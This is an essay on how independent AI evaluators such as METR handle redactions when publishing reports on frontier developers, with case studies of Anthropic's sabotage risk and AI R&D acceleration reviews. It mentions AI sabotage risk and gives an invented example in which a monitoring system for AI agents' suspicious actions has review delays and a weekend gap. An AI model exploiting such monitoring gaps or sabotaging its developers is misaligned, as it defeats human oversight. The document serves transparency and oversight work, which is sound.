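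A report can fail the test even with a low score. If a tester confidently and correctly identifies the company behind one damaging finding, the intermediary should rewrite that finding, even if the other eleven guesses were wrong. Confident wrong guesses matter too, because readers may make the same mistake and blame a company for something its rival did. The intermediary can then remove the misleading clue or ask the company responsible for permission to name it.

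To test the redactions, the intermediary tells testers what kind of detail it removed from each passage, such as a date or a number, and asks them to fill it in. They will often find the answer elsewhere in the same report, perhaps in a footnote or an appendix that nobody thought to change. The intermediary uses their notes to decide which passages to rewrite, and should then test those passages again.

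Developers can also undo the anonymity after publication. If three of the four tell journalists that a finding isn't about them, readers can infer that it's about the fourth. Each developer should agree beforehand not to confirm or deny that an anonymous finding is about its own models.

### Charts, files and earlier releases

A chart can reveal numbers that the text leaves out. Many charts in PDFs and on web pages store the exact position of every point, so a reader with free software may be able to recover a score to several decimal places even though the axis has only a few labels. A chart pasted from a spreadsheet may have the whole spreadsheet embedded in it. The intermediary can avoid both problems by drawing the chart from rounded figures and publishing it as an image.

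If "Company B" means the same company throughout a report, a reader who identifies it in one chart has identified it in all of them. The intermediary can prevent this by using new labels and colours for each chart and changing the order of the companies, but readers can then no longer see whether the same company did badly in several areas.

Files can contain more than appears on the page. Word processors may save authors' names, comments and deleted text. A black rectangle over a sentence in a PDF often leaves the words underneath, where anyone can copy them, and a cropped screenshot may still include the part outside the crop. The safest method is to delete the secret text, paste what remains into a new document and make the public file from that. After the last edit, someone should extract all the text from the public file and search it for the codenames, people and numbers that the intermediary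 removed. They should do the same for the web page and any downloadable data, and check that no file name contains a codename.

The intermediary should also compare the report with whatever it and the developers have already published on the subject. A number it removes may already be in the appendix of an earlier report. Software can list every difference between two versions of a document in seconds, so removing a secret from a corrected version shows readers where to find it in the old one. The intermediary therefore has to check thoroughly before the first release.

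### Sign-off and the record of changes

Two people should sign off on the final files. The lead author confirms that the conclusions are still the ones the evaluators reached and that the remaining text doesn't overstate the evidence. Someone who took no part in the evaluation or the negotiations confirms that the files contain every agreed change and no others. A last-minute edit can restore confidential information or soften a finding, and neither person is likely to catch both problems.

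For each change, the intermediary should record the old and new wording, who asked for it, the grounds for the request, the decision and the reason for that decision. It should also record changes of tone, since these can alter a reader's impression without removing any facts. The record puts all the report's secrets in one file, so the intermediary should store it with the sealed notes.

An intermediary can publish a version of the report without the confidential information. When Anthropic revised its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. Developers can keep similar records. OpenAI, for example, recorded which of the outside assessors' recommendations it had adopted on its methods for testing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, and why it had rejected the others.

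The number of removals is usually also safe to publish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that METR had seen a version of an earlier Anthropic report containing five passages missing from the public version. A count gives readers a rough idea of how much was removed, although a passage could be anything from a name to a full page.

### Settling disputes

An intermediary that decides disputes itself avoids delay, but the developer has to trust its judgement. A mistake can be permanent because nobody can take back a published secret, and a developer that feels badly treated may not return. Readers also have to trust the intermediary to resist pressure from the developer. METR's high bar for contesting redactions shows that even an evaluator with control of its report may choose to accept redactions it could refuse.

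A neutral referee can reassure both sides, but using one adds about a week and gives one more person access to the confidential information. The one-week estimate is realistic only if the two sides choose the referee in advance, because finding someone who understands the subject and has no ties to either side could take longer than the rest of the review. A referee needs the same independence and power to compel action that Charnock and colleagues want an oversight board to have, so the contract should make the referee's rulings binding.

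METR has done work for Anthropic that resembles a referee's. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public (METR, 2025). METR asked for more evidence, and both the report and its review went through several revisions. A referee who reopened every question in this way would take far longer than a week. To save time, each side could propose a wording and the referee could pick one without changing it, as arbitrators do with salary offers in American baseball. Each side would then have a reason to propose moderate wording, since the referee would probably reject an extreme version.

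The intermediary can also publish the disagreement, as METR did in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that the risk in question was very low, but it based this partly on evidence that had emerged since the model's release, and said the report itself didn't adequately support the conclusion. When Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR wrote an updated review to cover them, published both reviews and recommended that readers use the original review.

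Publishing a disagreement takes little time and lets readers judge for themselves, as long as they can see what the two sides are arguing about. This worked for METR because it could describe Anthropic's reasoning openly. When the two sides disagree about whether a fact is confidential, the intermediary can report only that they disagree, and readers can't tell who is right. If this happens often, readers may stop trusting both sides.

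The intermediary should settle disputes about its own conclusions and wording, and publish the developer's reply if the developer wants to make one. A referee should decide whether a detail is secret enough to remove.

### One paragraph from draft to release

Suppose that an evaluator plans to publish a report on Birch, one of the four invented developers, on 15 March 2027. The private report contains this paragraph, marked for publication:

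> Birch's monitoring system sends suspicious actions by its AI agents to staff for review. Three people do this work, on weekdays only. The number of alerts doubled in January, when agents began helping to train Birch's next model, Kestrel. Of the 240 alerts we sampled, 31 waited more than 48 hours, against Birch's target of 24. Birch had told its board that staff reviewed every alert within a day. We conclude that human review is too slow to stop a harmful action in progress.

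Birch first sends a correction saying that four of the delayed alerts were duplicates, so the sample should be 236 alerts, of which 27 waited more than 48 hours. The evaluator checks the logs and agrees. Birch then asks for three redactions.

It wants to remove the date and the reason for the rise in alerts because they reveal an unreleased model. The evaluator accepts this in full, because readers can understand the problem without knowing about Kestrel, as long as they know that the workload doubled.

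Birch also asks the evaluator to remove everything about staffing and delays, arguing that it describes an unfixed security weakness. An attacker who knew that nobody checked alerts at weekends could strike on a Friday night. The evaluator withholds the number of reviewers and their working days until Birch fixes the problem or 90 days pass, whichever comes first. It keeps the delays in the report because they don't tell an attacker when to act.

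Finally, Birch wants to remove the sentence about its board, claiming it is commercially sensitive. The evaluator asks what a competitor could do with the information, and Birch has no answer. Birch would also have had little reason to object if the statement to the board had been true. The evaluator refuses, Birch appeals, and the referee rules for the evaluator four days later.

The outside tester then recovers one of the removed facts. A chart in the appendix shows the average delay for each day of the week, with a tall bar for Friday. The evaluator replaces the chart with a single average for the whole week. The published paragraph reads:

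> Birch's monitoring system sends suspicious actions by its AI agents to staff for review. After the number of alerts doubled, Birch did not have enough reviewers to keep up. Of the 236 alerts we sampled, 27 waited more than 48 hours, when Birch's target was 24 hours. Birch had told its board that staff reviewed every alert within a day. We conclude that human review is too slow to stop a harmful action in progress. We have withheld details that could help an attacker, and will publish them when Birch has fixed the problem or on 13 June, whichever comes first.

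## Telling readers what was withheld

Readers learn from the last sentence of Birch's paragraph that the evaluator withheld some details, why, and when it will release them. They don't learn who wanted the details removed, how much is missing or whether the conclusion depends on it. A redaction statement is meant to cover these points. It is a published note on whether anyone removed information, who did so, on what grounds and whether the removal matters to the conclusions.

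A redacted report remains usable if readers can tell which of its conclusions they can still check. Suppose three conclusions rest on published figures and a fourth on a deleted chapter. Readers who know this can use the first three normally and treat the fourth as an expert's opinion. If they know only that "some information" is missing, they have to be equally suspicious of all four.

### What to put in the statement

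Readers most need to know about material redactions, which remove evidence that the report's conclusions depend on. Removing an engineer's name is hardly ever material, but removing the number of test runs often is. The evaluator should decide which redactions are material, because a developer has an interest in calling every removal minor. The evaluator should also name the conclusions that readers must take on trust, since readers can't tell from a single verdict on the whole report which conclusions to be careful about.

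The statement should link each reason to the removals it covers. If a report gives "safety and commercial sensitivity" as the reasons for 20 removals, readers cannot tell whether safety accounts for 19 of them or one. The evaluator should also give the number and rough length of the removals, and separate those it chose to make from those the developer requested.

Readers also need to know whether the withheld evidence would raise or lower their estimates. METR told them this in November 2026, after reading the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and other non-public data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said the public version understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating. Readers who can't see the evidence at least know to raise their estimates of that acceleration.

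Finally, the statement should cover evidence that the report relies on but never included. A developer that leaves a secret out of its first draft has nothing to redact later. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on internal tests and monitoring that it left out, so describing it as having "no redactions" would have been accurate but misleading. METR said that it had not reviewed whether leaving them out was appropriate.

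For the report on Birch, the statement might read:

> Birch asked us to remove three things. We removed two, about 20 words in all, and replaced a chart that would have revealed one of them. A referee upheld our refusal to remove the third. One of the removed passages is commercially sensitive, and the other, which we will publish by 13 June, could help an attacker. Our conclusion that human review is too slow rests on the 236 alerts described in the report. Readers cannot check from the report our finding that Birch had too few reviewers. The details we removed would not weaken either finding.

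The statement says "commercially sensitive" because a more exact phrase, such as "concerns an unreleased model", would have told Birch's rivals about Kestrel.

### The October 2025 review of Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic has published one report whose redactions an outsider checked in detail. In that report, from October 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR, which had read the unredacted version, to comment publicly on the redactions.

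METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions by their scope, Anthropic's stated reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they were material to METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and how its internal research was going. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers had some assurance that nobody had quietly altered the rest of the text.

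Anthropic said the redactions were meant to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that those reasons covered the removed passages. It thought publishing them would have done little for transparency or safety and might have done harm, so it found the redactions justified on balance.

METR objected to losing one part of the argument, in which Anthropic had used non-public information to rule out a dramatic jump in ability from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1. METR recommended including a summary instead. The final report then disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute, which measures how much computation a model's performance would have required if training methods had stayed the same, and that METR had seen some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. The estimate and the details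 stayed secret, and METR identified them as the only material redactions.

A reader can therefore tell what to take on trust. The public evidence supports most of the case about Opus 4, but METR's agreement that the case also covers Opus 4.1 depends on information that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

METR also published the list of assumptions it had asked Anthropic to confirm, though it couldn't publish the answers. An outside specialist can see from the questions alone whether METR forgot to ask about something important. METR had redacted some wording in a similar checklist in its GPT-5 report. Sato listed those redactions in a forum reply, but the list belonged in the report, where every reader would find it.

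This was an easy test of the method because the redactions were small, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, and METR was judging changes to someone else's report.

### One sentence for four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 opened with a one-sentence statement that, except where noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. The statement gave no reasons or amounts, and it covered all four companies together, so readers could not tell from it whether one had removed far more than another.

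METR did not treat the unmarked removals of supporting detail as grounds for what it called a "qualified" statement. In financial auditing, an auditor issues a similarly named "qualified opinion" when the accounts are sound except in some stated respect. But financial auditors usually decide in advance how large an error must be to count as material, and METR had no such threshold to show its readers. Anyone who read only the one-sentence statement could have assumed that almost nothing was missing.

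A separate line for each company would have told readers more, but it would also have let them compare how secretive the companies were, and METR was trying to avoid comparisons. This comparison seems worth allowing, because a company that expects readers to see its total number of removals has a reason to ask for fewer.

Unmarked removals also keep readers from distinguishing a claim with thin support from one for which the evaluator has strong evidence that it can't publish. An evaluator could put a symbol after every claim that has unpublished support. Because the symbol would mark the claim and not the gap in the text, it wouldn't show where the secret had been.

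### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

METR faced far heavier redactions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them, so the public has a strong interest in knowing whether this is happening.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, internal surveys and documents on research that AI had done by itself. They also interviewed about 15 employees. According to METR's account, quoted by thezvi, METR then gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions also removed the detailed description of the data METR had seen,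 so METR published a summary of it instead. In a few cases, Anthropic had considered information too sensitive to show METR at all.

METR still published its headline estimate, that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of the figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

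Some of the support for this estimate is also public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR could discuss three recent unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and give the months their training ended. It could also report that employees who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, although METR considered such informal polls very weak evidence.

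Readers can estimate how much the unreleased models matter. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. Outsiders can't rerun tests on those newer models.

Readers have less information about what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae, but called that number very uncertain. METR also saw no sign of a serious bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi notes, and METR said that its own view had changed several times and that it wasn't confident in it. Readers should probably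 give the conclusion about bottlenecks much less weight than the benchmark figures.

METR's agreement let it say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on what was missing. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, METR published a table of important evidence showing what it could and could not discuss after the redactions. METR said it had accounted for every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, either in the table or elsewhere in the text.

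Such a table is more useful than a single sentence because it shows readers where the support for a conclusion has gaps, but its entries can only be as specific as the developer allows. METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe without disclosing what Anthropic had told it to remove.

| | Sabotage risk report, October 2025 | Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Research acceleration, November 2026 |
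|---|---|---|---|
| Who removed information | Anthropic, from its own report | Any of four companies, from METR's report | Anthropic, from METR's report |
| Stated grounds | Misuse and commercial sensitivity | None in the statement | Confidential information that could help other developers |
| Amount | Fairly small | Not stated | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| How readers could tell | A mark at each removal | A note only where METR thought the removal highly relevant | A table, and explanations in the text |
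| Material? | Yes, in two places that METR named | No, apart from any noted exceptions | Yes, extensively |
| What readers take on trust | That the conclusion also covers Opus 4.1 | METR's judgement of what was important | How METR interpreted the evidence, especially on bottlenecks |

### The dispute over the November redactions

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the day the report came out, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder for others to check. McCandlish said the company had decided not to share exactly what was driving the acceleration because the information was commercially sensitive and publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks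 that concerned METR. McCandlish called this a tradeoff and thought Anthropic had made the right call, but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

McCandlish also pointed out that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions, many of which McCandlish shared. Most of this research happens inside a few companies, so without the report outsiders would have had little sense of how fast it was moving. On this view, the alternative to a heavily redacted report was hardly any independent evidence.

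The roadmap argument is strong when it concerns methods. Suppose most of a company's acceleration came from letting AI agents choose which experiments to run. A rival that learned this could move its spending to the same method the next day, and both companies would then be moving faster. Any informative summary of that finding would therefore do some harm.

McCandlish's reasoning is weaker for measurements, because a rival can't learn how to speed up its own research from a more exact figure for Anthropic's speedup. Yet KSL reports that the redactions limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Perhaps those estimates would have revealed something about the methods, or perhaps Anthropic removed more than McCandlish's reasoning required. Outsiders can't tell, nor can they distinguish removals made for safety from those made for commercial reasons. Anthropic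 was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it an unusually strong interest in what outsiders learned about its research.

This reasoning also has the awkward consequence that the public would see less as the danger grew. The better a company's AI became at speeding up research, the more its evidence would help a rival, so the company would have to withhold more of it.

METR raised the main objection itself, saying that the report did not make the evidence transparent and that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal for questions this important. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team, and according to uncutnews.ch,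 most but not all of the project's staff agreed with the estimate of a doubling. Readers therefore have to trust a majority opinion about ambiguous evidence, which is riskier than trusting someone to copy a number correctly.

METR also depends on Anthropic's goodwill for future access. A commenter objected to this kind of dependence after Wijk and colleagues investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. In this case, though, METR published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown, and it said plainly how much evidence was missing.

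thezvi accepted the redactions as the price of getting the report, but read METR as implying that the hidden case was stronger than the public one. METR's remark about several plausible interpretations gives that reading only limited support. When an evaluator doesn't say which way the missing evidence points, readers tend to assume that it supports what they already believed.

### When a redaction mark reveals the secret

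METR's difficulty in describing some redactions is easy to reproduce. Suppose that an evaluator investigates why Cedar's research has sped up, and Cedar asks it to remove one answer from this list:

> More computing power: no effect
> More researchers: no effect
> Better training data: [redacted]
> New software for running experiments: no effect

Cedar saw no need to hide "no effect" in the other three lines, so the missing answer is presumably that better training data made the difference. The evaluator removed only a couple of words, but a rival now knows where to spend its money. A conventional redaction statement would make things worse by adding that the removed words were material and commercially sensitive.

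The evaluator could instead write: "We examined four possible causes, and at least one had a large effect. At Cedar's request, we do not say which." Readers would not learn the findings on three causes that could be safely disclosed, but the wording protects the secret unless one of the four causes is much more likely than the others. If Cedar has publicly denied hiring more researchers or buying more computers, only two causes remain, and it would be better to leave out the list of causes too.

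It is safest to decide before the investigation whether the report will redact the answer to a sensitive question, whatever that answer turns out to be. Otherwise the decision to redact depends on the answer, and readers can infer the answer from the redaction. METR did publish that faster growth in training compute was not the cause at Anthropic, but this probably revealed little because many other explanations remained.

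### Reducing how much readers must take on trust

A second reviewer with access to the full evidence could check METR's interpretation. Anthropic has used more than one reviewer before. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* together with METR's review and one by two colleagues at Anthropic. An employee's review can catch errors, but it won't reassure anyone who distrusts the company. For the November assessment, the most useful second reviewer would have been an outsider who doubted that AI was speeding up research much.

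This reviewer might need a week to read the 100-page report and the main evidence, and wouldn't need to repeat the 11 weeks of work. The reviewer could then publish a page on whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether each group of redactions was necessary. METR gave a verdict on whether redactions were necessary in October 2025. It was less able to do so in November 2026, when the redactions were to its own report.

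If two reviewers each had a one-in-five chance of endorsing a conclusion the evidence didn't support, and their mistakes were independent, both would endorse it one time in 25. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because both would see only what Anthropic chose to show them and might share the same assumptions. Anthropic would also have to trust one more person with its secrets.

METR could get some of the same benefit without giving anyone new access. It could publish each team member's estimate anonymously, so readers could see how much the estimates differed. Evaluators could also write down what they expect to find before they see any confidential data. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, which makes its conclusion more persuasive because the hidden evidence must have changed some minds.

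Governments could receive evidence that is withheld from the public. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises a METR proposal to let developers share sensitive information with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. thezvi goes further and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A government can demand evidence that a company kept even from METR, and can act on what it finds.

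Disclosure to government is probably the best remedy for evidence about methods, which may stay too dangerous to publish for some time. But it does little for the public unless officials at least say publicly whether METR's conclusions match the full evidence. It also works only if the government wants to examine the evidence, and ETV Bharat notes that the Trump administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves. A government that wants its own country's companies to win an AI race might also be tempted to pass that evidence on to them.

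Delayed release works better for commercial secrets, if each redacted passage has a review date after which the developer must justify keeping it secret. But readers need evidence about acceleration quickly. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, a six-month delay covers as much progress as a year used to. A delay of three months would be reasonable for measurements and 12 months for methods, with an extension if a method would still help others go faster.

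McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress within weeks. A company's later report can add useful evidence, but it doesn't replace releasing the redacted passages, because the company again chooses what to include. Ideally, the company would go through METR's table and say, entry by entry, what it can now disclose.

An evaluator can also replace an exact value with a range, provided it explains what kind of range it is. Otherwise, readers can't tell a range that hides a known number from one like METR's "1.3x or 3x", which expresses uncertainty about a quantity nobody knows exactly. Suppose Cedar's training became 2.4 times as efficient in a year. The evaluator could write, "The gain was between 2 and 3 times. We have seen the exact figure, and our conclusion would be the same anywhere in this range." Readers then lose almost nothing. If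 the conclusion would hold at 3 but not at 2, the evaluator should say so, because readers would then be relying on its word.

An evaluator can give a range in place of a confidential number, but not in place of an internal document or an interview with a researcher. METR drew on both at Anthropic. For that kind of evidence, the evaluator can say how many people it interviewed, whether they agreed and whether any document contradicted them.
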